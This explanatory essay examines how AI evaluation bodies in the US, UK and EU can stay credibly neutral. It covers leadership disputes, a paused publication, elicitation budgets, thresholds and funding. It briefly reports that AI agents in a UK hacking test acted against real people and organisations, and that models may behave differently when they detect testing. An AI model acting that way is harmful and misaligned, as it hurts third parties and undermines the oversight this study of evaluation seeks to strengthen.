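The earliest accusation was about a scientist's beliefs. In March 2024 the technology news site VentureBeat reported that NIST staff had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to a senior post at the agency's new AI Safety Institute. They reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members give high priority to preventing an AI catastrophe. Critics say this priority draws attention away from harms people can already measure, such as bias and misinformation.

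In a 2023 blog post, Christiano estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. His close association with this view was enough to raise the question of intellectual bias.

The evidence for a revolt is weak. VentureBeat relied on two anonymous sources "with direct knowledge of the situation," and did not say whether they worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave. One source also complained that the department had rushed Christiano through the hiring process in secret, an objection to the department's conduct that would apply whatever the candidate believed. But suspicion of effective altruism's influence predated the report. In December 2023, House members from both parties criticised NIST for planning research grants without announcing a competition. One grant might have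 gone to RAND, a think tank that VentureBeat linked to the movement.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" to study the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that Biden's executive order on AI had assigned to the institute. But Kaushik also sympathised with the NIST scientists. Their agency was used to measuring things that exist, and the institute was supposed to evaluate hypothetical risks. Some of the unease may therefore have been about whether the subject was mature enough for a measurement agency, whoever led the work.

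The U.S. Department of Commerce appointed Christiano head of AI safety in April 2024. Its announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes his job as designing and conducting tests of the most advanced models, with a focus on national security, and contributing guidance on how to reduce their risks. He had led OpenAI's language model alignment team and pioneered a technique for training models on human feedback. He had also started one of the first outside projects to test companies' models, which became the nonprofit METR.

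The department announced him along with four other leaders, including Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist whose job was to bring in the opinions of civil society groups. The institute's chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, was a NIST veteran. This mix resembles the National Academies' approach of seating a person with strong views among people with different backgrounds, although nobody described it that way.

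#### His beliefs and his tests

Christiano's estimate of takeover risk was more likely to influence which dangers the institute tested for, and how much effort it spent looking for them, than how a particular model scored on a hacking test. It could also have influenced his advice on reducing risks, which depends more on judgments of value and probability than on scores.

In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The testers compared each model with earlier ones and warned against treating the results as a verdict on a model's safety. This is the caution expected of measurement scientists, and it is some evidence against the fear that the institute would exaggerate the danger. But the reports did not separate Christiano's contribution from everyone else's.

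He also had a more conventional tie, which drew less attention than his beliefs. He was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors, until he stepped down in April 2024 to take the government job. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, but a few months later his new employer agreed to test Anthropic's models. If he needed permission to take part in those tests, outsiders would probably not have learned of it, because agencies generally keep such authorizations confidential.

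### Collin Burns's four days

In April 2026 the dispute was over a past employer of Collin Burns, the Commerce Department's choice to run CAISI. He had co-written two widely used tests of AI models, one of general knowledge and one of mathematics, so he knew the center's work well. He had also worked at OpenAI and then, from December 2024, at Anthropic.

The two accounts of what happened next differ. *The Washington Post*, as quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), reported that Burns started on a Monday and that the White House pushed him out that Thursday. Anonymous sources told the paper that officials were concerned about his work for Anthropic and that some senior White House figures had not heard about his selection in advance. The Commerce Department told Mitchell, of the conservative Daily Signal, that it had decided to "move in a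 different direction." In her account, Burns was still in the "onboarding process" when the department picked someone else.

These accounts are mostly compatible, since a new director can be in his first week and still be filling in forms. They differ on who made the decision and why, and the department's statement gave no reason. The Post's explanation relies on unnamed sources, but the background makes it plausible. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk, and the two sides were fighting in court when Burns arrived.

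Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, wrote that Burns was "bumped because of his association with Anthropic," and that Burns had given up valuable stock in the company to take the job. Ball was drawing an inference, but he had no obvious reason to embarrass an administration he had worked for.

A worry about Burns's former employer, Anthropic, would have been reasonable. Selling his shares would have removed his direct financial interest, but the impartiality rule would still have covered the company for a year after he left. A director who has to stay out of work involving one of the five companies whose models his office tests can't do the whole job, though officials could have authorized Burns to take part.

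The White House's reported handling of the case does not fit well with a concern about partiality. Officials could have raised that concern before Burns started, just as the FDA could have read Sanjay Kaul's abstracts before inviting him. They seem to have objected only to his connection to Anthropic, which the government was fighting, although the center also tested models from OpenAI, where he had worked earlier. If they feared he would favour Anthropic, the government's hostility to the company was an equally good reason to doubt the neutrality of any replacement.

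The department replaced a specialist in testing AI models with Chris Fall, an experienced manager of government science. Hansen's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* lists senior posts at the Energy Department, the Office of Naval Research and MITRE, a research nonprofit, and none at an AI developer. The change made the center look less attached to any one company but left it with less expertise.

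### The reports stop

Six weeks later the accusation shifted from the center's leaders to the White House. In June 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the anonymous sources said the pause would last while officials carried out an executive order on AI that President Trump had signed on 2 June. The center could still test models and share results within the government. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction.

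Security may have been a reason for the instruction. The Journal reported that it came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. A detailed public report might show attackers which model to use. The order set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability, run by the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency. But the White House did not give this reason in its public reply to the Journal. Its spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

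Rivalry between officials is another explanation. Some in the administration thought the order gave a new group the work that CAISI was already doing. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a clash between Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, both of whom gained from the order while CAISI lost out. If so, the halt to CAISI's public communications resulted from a dispute over responsibilities rather than from any particular finding.

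Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) accepted that the National Security Agency should have a large role, but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible," because open findings help other researchers and companies. He cited the center's reports on DeepSeek, which had warned American businesses about security flaws. His objection is hard to dismiss as partisan because he belongs to the president's party, but it was about American competitiveness and hardly touched on independence.

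That same month, the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models because of their hacking ability, then lifted them after about two weeks. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, Anthropic said at the time that CAISI researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." The public therefore heard about the tests from the company that had the most to gain from a good result. The quotation may have been accurate, but CAISI had not published a report that readers could check it against.

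### Reporting to the White House

Fall resigned on 20 July, after about three months. Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, noted that nobody had given a reason. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department had not said so in April, when it announced him as the center's "next Director" and praised his scientific leadership. His departure is not evidence that anyone interfered with the tests, but it left the center without a permanent head. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director.

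In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Reuters cited The Information, a technology news site, whose White House source blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The same report said that Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the center six months earlier, which would have been around April, the month Burns lost his job. White House influence over the center therefore seems to have begun well before the plan to move its staff.

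ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, said that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The sources were two former government officials who wanted to protect people still working there. Critics worried that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The center still had no permanent director and had not resumed publishing, and Congress began asking why in August.

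Others told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. This argument has some merit. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and an office that small can easily lose its work to larger agencies, as the center apparently did in June. Access to the president's advisers might have prevented that. But developers and foreign governments would have more reason to doubt a favourable report on an American model if the president's staff had supervised the people who wrote it.

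Under GAO's auditing standards, this danger is a *structural threat*, which arises when an audit organisation's place in the government could affect its ability to report objectively. Auditors count it as a threat even if nobody has interfered. The halt on publication makes the threat worse here, because outsiders can't check unpublished reports for altered findings.

The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued in June that the administration's susceptibility to outside interests and its cuts to agencies undermined trust in its oversight of AI. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in late June to write the center into law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the bill.

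### The British and European bodies

The UK government has had fewer public disputes over its testers, though it recruits from the same places. Ian Hogarth, an investor with stakes in many AI companies, led the 2023 taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute. He agreed to sell his holdings in companies that build the largest models. The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. POLITICO reported in 2023 that people linked to effective altruism had gained influence over the government's AI plans, and Christiano faced a similar charge a few months later.

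In February 2025 British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, was concerned that bias had been cut from the evaluator's scope. Ministers usually choose which harms to test, and that choice can favour one side as much as the tests can.

Its leadership has also changed. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported that the interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been head of AI at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. That background gives him no obvious loyalty to an AI lab, but it may make people who distrust state surveillance trust him less.

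A newer arrangement could create a more ordinary conflict of interest. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* reported in 2026 that, according to the UK's AI minister, the institute would help direct a $675 million state AI investment fund. If the fund invests in a company whose models the institute later tests, the testers will be judging their own government's investment. The institute could avoid this by separating the staff who test models from those who help direct the fund, or by staying out of investment decisions about companies it tests.

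Under the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, a scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The panel helps develop evaluation methods and can alert the office to a model that may pose serious risks across the EU. Its members must be independent of every AI provider, may not take instructions from anyone, and must publish a declaration of interests.

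| | US center | UK institute | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Government staff, some from AI companies | Civil servants, some from AI companies | Outside experts who advise officials |
| Main rule on company ties | Staff stay out of matters involving a recent employer for a year, unless an official permits it | Civil servants declare outside interests, and some need approval for jobs they take after leaving | Members must be independent of all AI providers |
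| Rule on strong views | No specific rule | General duty to be objective and impartial | General duty to be objective and impartial |
| Power over a release | None | None | Can alert the AI Office, which has legal powers over developers |

The European rule on company ties is the strictest, and it is the easiest to check because the declarations are public. But it excludes many of the people who know the most about the largest models, because they work for the companies that build them. It also doesn't address the kind of tie that caused trouble for Christiano. An expert could meet the test of independence after ten years at a nonprofit that campaigns for a pause in AI development, or after ten years of ridiculing the idea of AI risk. All three systems call for such experts to be fair, but none explains how to check whether they are.

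### Why the field attracts these accusations

Few people know how to test the most advanced models, and most of them learned at AI companies or nonprofits. The companies own the models and the computers needed to run them. The nonprofits began studying catastrophic risks from AI when few others were interested, often with money from donors in effective altruism. When a government hires from these groups, critics may suspect testers from the companies of going easy on their former employers and testers from the nonprofits of exaggerating the danger. People from outside both groups may need a long time to learn the work.

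Some people belong to both groups, so their likely bias is harder to predict. Anthropic is a commercial developer that VentureBeat also linked to effective altruism. A tester who used to work there might favour the company's models out of loyalty, or judge them harshly because its staff take the risks so seriously. Under Bero and Grundy's test of predictability, it is therefore doubtful that Burns's old job creates a conflict of interest, except in a direct comparison between Anthropic and its competitors.

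Recusal works better for staff than for a director. Suppose the center has ten testers, two from each of the five companies with testing agreements. When a new model arrives, two testers recuse themselves and the other eight can still do the work. A director has nobody above them in the office to take over, and their decisions about which models to test first and how to spend the money affect all five companies at once.

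Experts also disagree deeply about how dangerous AI is. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or leave people permanently powerless, at 5%. But between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance of outcomes as bad as extinction at 10% or more. Christiano's 22% was well above the median, but many other researchers were also seriously worried. A government can't choose a neutral figure from this range, because a tester who thinks the risk is negligible also has a strong prior view.

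The disagreement matters because tests of AI models leave a lot to the testers' judgment. A model's score depends partly on *elicitation*, the effort testers spend on prompts, tools and repeated attempts to bring out the most it can do. Testers who expect danger have more reason to keep trying than those who expect none. The British team needed six hours to find its jailbreak in GPT-5.5. If it had given up after three, it would presumably have reported that it found none, and readers could not have told whether the safeguards were strong or the testers had stopped too soon.

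## What would credible neutrality require of an AI evaluation body?

*Credible neutrality* is impartiality that outsiders, including opponents, can check for themselves. Almost everyone who knows how to run AI evaluations has opinions about AI, so an evaluation body can't achieve credible neutrality by hiring people without them. A more practical standard, proposed in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), is that evaluators' views should not decide in advance which evidence they consider, how they interpret it or what they report. Outsiders can check this only if they can see the choices the evaluators made.

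### One hacking test, two honest testers

Suppose a government office wants to know whether a new model could help people break into computer networks. It gives the model 40 hacking tasks that take skilled professionals several hours each, and it will warn ministers if the model solves at least half. With the office's standard tools, the model solves 14 tasks (35%). The testers then rewrite the prompts, add better software and let the model work for up to 20 times as long. It solves the same 14 tasks and nine more, or 23 in all (57.5%). Only the second result calls for a warning.

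Now suppose that two testers disagree about how dangerous AI is. Both could defend every choice they make.

| Choice | Worried tester | Sceptical tester |
|---|---|---|
| Which threat to test | Unaided attacks on company networks, which could do the most damage | Help for ordinary criminals, who already use AI |
| How hard to elicit | Reports 57.5%, because a determined attacker would keep trying | Reports 35%, because few users would go to such lengths |
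| Human baseline | Junior analysts, who solve 18 of the 40 tasks | Senior specialists, who solve 30 |
| Threshold | 30%, because missing a danger costs more than a false alarm | 60%, because false alarms delay useful products |
| Wording | "The model solved most of the tasks" | "The model failed at 17 tasks, even with expert help" |

Both sentences in the last row are true. The threshold matters as much as the elicitation, because both scores would trigger a warning at a 30% threshold and neither would at 60%.

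The scores are also less precise than they look. If the 40 tasks are a random sample of the hacking tasks that matter, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to just over 50% for the 35% score, and from about 42% to 71% for the 57.5% score. Both intervals include the office's 50% threshold, so neither score is a clear pass or fail.

### Choosing the threat

Testers decide what to test for before they see the model. The UK's AI Security Institute said in an early account of its work that it concentrated on the misuse of AI for hacking or for chemical and biological harm, effects on society, and models that act on their own. Kalkar and colleagues think the field's focus on catastrophes neglects more common harms and lets developers set the agenda. Two of them organise a project that tests AI in everyday use, so they have a stake in changing that focus.

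UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that a ten-member network of government testers, including those of the UK, the US and the EU, had not agreed whether evaluations need a *risk model*, an account of how the ability they measure could lead to real harm. The members also had not agreed what to prioritise when time and money are short.

*Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that regulators require developers to state the assumptions behind their evaluations, such as that they have covered the main threats, that the test tasks resemble real attacks, and that the testers elicited enough of the model's capabilities. A government office could state its own assumptions in the same way, so that readers would know why it chose its tasks. But the paper also calls for AI development to halt if developers can't justify their assumptions, while conceding that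 many can't yet be justified. An office can publish its assumptions without adopting that rule, which places the burden of proof where a tester worried about AI would want it.

Kalkar and colleagues would also have lawmakers, rather than testers, decide which uses of AI need independent evaluation. Evaluators would then apply those criteria. This removes one way for testers' views to affect the result, but it allows politicians' views to affect it, since a minister can drop an awkward threat from the list. The office should therefore publish what it was told to test, who decided, and which threats it left out.

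### Deciding how hard to try

Elicitation makes the biggest difference in the example, and real tests show similar gaps. UK AISI limits how long a model can work on a task by giving it a budget of *tokens*, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. It then estimates the longest hacking task the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this estimate for the best models from roughly two hours to 14. The institute said earlier in 2026 that its longest task took 12 hours, so the higher figure may be partly an extrapolation. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study by UK AISI and the security company Irregular, also found that testers need large token budgets to see what recent models can do.

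Testers who are sceptical of larger token budgets also have evidence. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a much larger budget barely improved one model's success on a public set of hacking tasks, because the model used the extra tokens unproductively. But UK AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so testers can't assume that a budget that was enough for the last model will be enough for the next.

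UK AISI uses both approaches. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that it keeps the 2.5 million cap when tracking progress over time because, without a cap, the best models succeed too often for it to calculate how long a task they can handle. The institute admits that the cap understates what these models can do. A small budget is therefore reasonable for comparing models, and a large one for finding the most a model can do. A tester who hasn't written down which of these it is measuring can pick whichever budget gives the answer it prefers.

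#### Successes and failures are different evidence

If the question is whether the model could help a serious attacker, the score of 23 deserves more weight than the score of 14, provided the nine extra successes are real. A success shows that the model can do the task, while a failure shows only that these testers didn't get it to.

They might not be. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the same group of governments, warns that models sometimes search for the answers online or find solution files that testers left behind. Testers can also fit their prompts so closely to these 40 tasks that the prompts would not work on others. The guide calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using a few tasks to explore, 70% to 80% to tune the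 prompts, and the other 20% to 30% only for the final score. The guide mainly covers simpler question-and-answer tests, but the Network says its practices also suit many tests in which models use tools.

If the office followed this advice, the final score on its hypothetical 40-task test would depend on only about ten tasks. A model with a true success rate of 57.5% would solve fewer than five of those ten about 21% of the time, and in those cases the office would miss the danger. The office should either use several hundred tasks or admit that it can't tell which side of the threshold the model is on.

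#### Fixing the budget beforehand

The main safeguard is to write the test plan, including the elicitation budget, before anyone tests the model. The International Network considers this best practice, and would also have testers draft and approve their report before they start. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record a plan, justify any later changes, and report exploratory findings separately. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same for private auditors of AI companies. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits, and several of his co-authors work for organisations that test models. They have an interest in a larger auditing industry, but no obvious interest in limiting auditors' discretion.

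A fixed number of tokens could still be too low, so the office could instead set a stopping rule, such as doubling the budget until two increases in a row add no more than one solved task. UK AISI is working on a similar idea it calls "minimum informative budgets." It also recommends reporting a curve of scores at different budgets. If both testers in the example had to publish the full curve, they would report the same figures. They would then have to argue openly about how much an attacker would spend, which is a better question for outsiders to debate.

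*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that preregistration is more necessary when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, since a tester can run hundreds of versions and report one. Some researchers doubt that it helps with such experiments, but the paper's argument is persuasive, and it also applies to elicitation, where testers have to try many prompts.

#### A second team

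A plan written by worried testers will still reflect their worries. The office can have a second team, chosen because it expects a different answer, review the plan and repeat part of the work. In the example, the sceptical team would be most useful checking the nine extra successes for leaked answers and overfitted prompts. The worried team would check the 17 failures for signs that the model gave up early or refused.

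Governments already share some testing. In July 2026, UK AISI and its US counterpart jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. Each office can catch the other's mistakes, but a reader in China would have little reason to think either expected a different result. Private evaluators have a similar problem. Kalkar and colleagues cite research from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington advocacy group, which found that evaluators and developers' staff often share social circles and ideas about AI risk. A second team from those circles would add less to an evaluation than a team of, say, bank security staff who have seen many overhyped threats.

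### Choosing the human comparison

A score of 57.5% is hard for a minister to interpret, so testers usually compare models with people. UK AISI has timed human experts on just over a third of its shorter hacking tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest. It has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks, which matter most for judging the strongest models. The institute acknowledges that other experts might have been faster or slower.

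In the example, the model beats the junior analysts at 57.5% but not at 35%, and loses to the senior specialists either way. Both comparisons are fair. The comparison with juniors shows how far the model could extend a weak attacker's abilities, while the comparison with seniors shows whether it could replace a strong attacker. The office should choose its comparison group and time its members before it tests the model, and report results against both groups if it can afford to. It should also publish how it recruited them and whether it paid them for speed, because unmotivated experts would make any model look better.

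### Setting the threshold and wording the finding

A threshold combines evidence with a judgment about costs. Let p be the probability that the model would enable serious attacks, M the cost of missing that danger, and F the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × M, and a needless warning has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. The office should therefore warn ministers when

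p > F / (F + M)

If missing a real danger would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, the office should warn when the probability of danger is above 10%. If the two errors would be equally bad, it should warn only when the probability is above 50%. Test results help the office estimate that probability, but how bad each error would be is mostly a question of value. Two testers who agree completely on the evidence can therefore still disagree about whether to warn.

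Testers have no special authority on those costs, so somebody else should set the threshold and publish it before the test. Kalkar and colleagues would have lawmakers and standards bodies set the rules and treat evaluators' findings as "evidence, not verdicts." The companies shouldn't set the threshold either. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. That may be a sensible threshold for emergency powers, but it comes from a company the law would restrain.

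The wording of the finding should then let readers apply a different threshold. UK AISI's full statement of a typical result is a good template. It gives the AI model, the token budget, the success rate and the human time needed, and limits the claim to tasks like those in the test. In the example, the office could report that the model solved 14 of 40 tasks at the standard budget and 23 at the largest budget tested, with a confidence interval for each. It could add that one team considered three of the extra successes doubtful, and explain why.

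Recording disagreement in this way has a precedent in the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by about 100 experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Without taking a vote, its 2025 edition reported that some experts thought humans losing control of AI was implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it had a modest chance but deserved attention because it would be so severe. This approach suits a literature review better than a test, because ministers who must decide quickly can't act on a list of opinions. A testing office should give its best estimate first and then the dissent.

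### Protecting the people who run the tests

These procedures won't last if a company or a minister can replace the testers, suppress their reports or cut off their funding. An evaluation body also needs rules for its staff and protection from this kind of interference.

#### Disclosed opinions and recent employers

An AI evaluation body could easily follow the National Academies in disclosing strong views instead of banning them. Its staff list would include Paul Christiano's estimate of a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a colleague's article calling such estimates fantasy. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify than financial ones, and leave the question to further research. Disclosure helps readers see whose choices to check and helps the body choose a second team that disagrees with the first, but it doesn't show who has a closed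 mind.

Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors hold no direct shares in the company they audit, and that everyone else on the audit disclose theirs. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction. Because there are so few experts, they would let a recent employee do a narrow technical task on an audit that someone else leads. Under this rule, Collin Burns could have advised on a test of an Anthropic model that someone else ran.

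The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard already requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts and forbids payment that depends on results. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, also recommend rotating evaluators, because people who repeatedly return to the same company can grow too friendly with its staff. The drawback is that each new evaluator has to learn how the company's systems work.

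#### A head who is hard to fire

The proposals from Brundage and Kalkar mostly concern private auditors, so they barely cover who can dismiss the head of a government office. The head of GAO has the strongest protection, serving a single 15-year term that only Congress can cut short. Kalkar and colleagues describe a weaker version at Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts. Separate trustees must approve a board member's removal.

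Congress would find it hard to give this protection to the head of an office inside the Commerce Department. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress couldn't protect the single director of a powerful consumer finance agency from dismissal by the president. An office that only tests models and publishes the results has much less power, so judges might treat it differently. Congress could avoid the problem by placing the evaluator in the legislative branch, alongside GAO. It could also require the president to publish reasons for a dismissal, which would have required an explanation of why Burns served only four days.

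#### A right to publish

The office should publish its findings by default. Only a named official should be able to block publication, in writing and for a stated reason such as security. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that each evaluation produce a public statement of its scope, result and limits, while the company and the oversight body receive the full report. The company could respond to the findings but not suppress them.

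An evaluation body gives outsiders a reason to believe its reassuring results when it also publishes embarrassing ones. According to its website, UK AISI did this in 2026 when it disclosed that AI agents in one of its own hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations.

Private evaluators have less freedom. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their labs with access like that of employees. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing the findings have already begun. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer with too much control over evaluators' notes and records could undermine the assessment's credibility. They recommend settling access, confidentiality and conflicts of interest in the contract, before the evaluators find anything.

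#### Money that nobody can cut quickly

An AI evaluation body needs funding that doesn't depend on the current minister or on the companies it tests. According to ABC News, OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the US center more money and support. OpenAI may sincerely want a stronger evaluator, but a center that owed its budget to one developer's lobbying would look less neutral to other developers.

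Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pool money in a common fund, starting with members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This would stop any one company from choosing and paying its own evaluator, but companies would be free to leave. Kalkar and colleagues want a compulsory fund. Companies would pay fees based on the work involved, and a separate administrator would choose the evaluators and pay them for completing the work, whatever they found. Part of the money would be reserved for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the first evaluators could block.

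Proposals to fund AI evaluators through industry fees borrow from two existing systems. US companies pay for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their auditors, and drug makers have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992. The fees protect an agency from retaliation by a single company, but not from politicians. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves the accounting board's budget and can replace its members, and Congress has to renew the drug fees every five years. Critics of the FDA have long complained that the fees make it too eager to please industry. Governments could at least give their testers five-year budgets, so that a minister who dislikes a report can't cut their funding the same year.

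### Objections

Critics could argue that these requirements would still drive away most of the experts. A ban on strong views would, so the proposals rely on disclosure instead. Limits on shares and recent jobs would also shrink the pool. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that many experts own shares in the companies that build the most advanced models, and that some can't sell quickly because the companies are private. A government can partly offset this by buying out shares or training people from other fields. Until it does, it will have to accept some testers with ties to the companies and limit what they decide.

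A deeper objection is that refusing to judge risk is itself a stance. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) were honest about the limits of their tests when they declined to say whether OpenAI's o1 was safe to release. But a company can release a model unless someone stops it, so an evaluator who offers no judgment effectively leaves the decision to the company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state an overall conclusion, such as agreeing with a company that its risk is currently low. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to stick to evidence. The two positions are compatible if different people do each job. The testers could publish their measurements, and a panel with known and varied views could then interpret them, so readers would know whose stance the interpretation reflected.

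Secrecy makes much of this harder to check. The office can't publish its hacking tasks or the prompts that got round a model's safeguards, because attackers could use them and developers could train on them. Canada's AI safety institute recommends *selective disclosure*, which UK AISI summarises as being open about aims and methods but withholding dangerous details. The office could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its secret plan beforehand, so that anyone who later received the plan could confirm it hadn't changed. A second team with security clearance could inspect the rest.

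Some tests can hide each side's secrets from the other. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which AVERI tested Google's Gemini in a secure computing environment. Google couldn't see the questions, and AVERI couldn't see the model's inner workings. But AVERI gave its report to Google in confidence, and nobody published a safety score, so the public had nothing to check.

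Speed is the most practical objection. Kalkar and colleagues report that the leading labs release a new model about every two months on average, and cite reports that developers demand very fast results from outside evaluators. An office can save time by writing one plan for every model of a given type. Researchers did this in an experiment described in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026). After testing 14 existing models, they registered their data, 11 test configurations and analysis rules on 25 March 2026. They then applied these to six models released later, so no one could have tuned the plan to those models. Hacking tests take far more work than that experiment did, so some deadlines will still be too short. In those cases the office should list the steps it skipped, and Kalkar and colleagues are right that "insufficient evidence" should count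 as a valid result.

### What rests on evidence, and where the analogy breaks

Researchers have tested some of these requirements on AI models and others only in fields such as medicine. The rest are inferred from how drug reviewers, auditors and other evaluators work.

| Requirement | Who backs it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Report scores at several elicitation budgets | UK AISI | Direct tests on AI models |
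| Fix the plan beforehand | International Network, Brundage and colleagues, Kalkar and colleagues | Evidence from medical trials and psychology; one AI experiment shows it is feasible |
| Have a second team repeat work | Kalkar and colleagues, for disputed findings | Studies of analysts, judges and panels; none of AI testers |
| Let others set thresholds | Kalkar and colleagues | Analogy with regulators |
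| Record objections and dissent | Brundage and colleagues, Kalkar and colleagues | Some evidence that having to explain a judgment improves it |
| Disclose published positions | National Academies, for their own committees | Mixed evidence on trust, none on accuracy |
| Limit shares and recent jobs | Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 | Evidence that ties sway FDA advisers and forensic experts |
| Protect the head and the right to publish | Kalkar and colleagues, on publishing | Analogy with government auditors |
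| Separate the money | Kalkar and colleagues, Tech Policy Press | Evidence that sponsors' studies favour sponsors; little on how to design a fund |

The best-supported items are the easiest to adopt, and an office could do so without waiting for a new law. The items with the weakest evidence would have mattered most in Washington in 2026. The weak evidence isn't a reason to drop them, because researchers can't randomly assign job security to agency heads to test its effect.

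The analogy with drugs and chemicals is useful for questions about people. An expert who has published a view, or who used to work for a manufacturer, raises much the same doubts at an AI office as at the FDA. The analogy works less well for the tests themselves, because AI testers both produce and judge the evidence. They are therefore more like the therapy researchers than like FDA advisers, and have more need for a fixed plan.

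Drug reviewers also have settled measures. They can disagree about how many prevented heart attacks justify one fatal bleed, but they count deaths in the same way. Brundage and colleagues say that nobody has yet produced generally accepted criteria for auditing the most advanced AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that researchers also don't agree on how large an effect of AI has to be to matter in practice. AI tests can also become too easy as models improve. GPT-5.5 solved five of UK AISI's six longest hacking tasks on every attempt, even under the low token cap, so the institute needed harder tests. Unlike a drug, a model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

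AI developers change their models often, whereas a drug remains the same molecule for decades and the EPA can rely on a reference dose for many years. UK AISI tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and then a newer one, which became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. A finding about the first version would have been out of date before most readers saw it. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when the model or its safeguards change enough.

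The largest difference is access. Drug makers have to give the FDA their trial results, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that outside evaluators need developers' permission. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers also decide what form that access takes, and researchers who probe models without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats. The industry's position, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), is that companies should use outside assessments "where appropriate." An evaluator who publishes a harsh finding may therefore get less access to the next model. Disclosure and recusal can't fix this, because the pressure affects every tester in the office, whatever their opinions.

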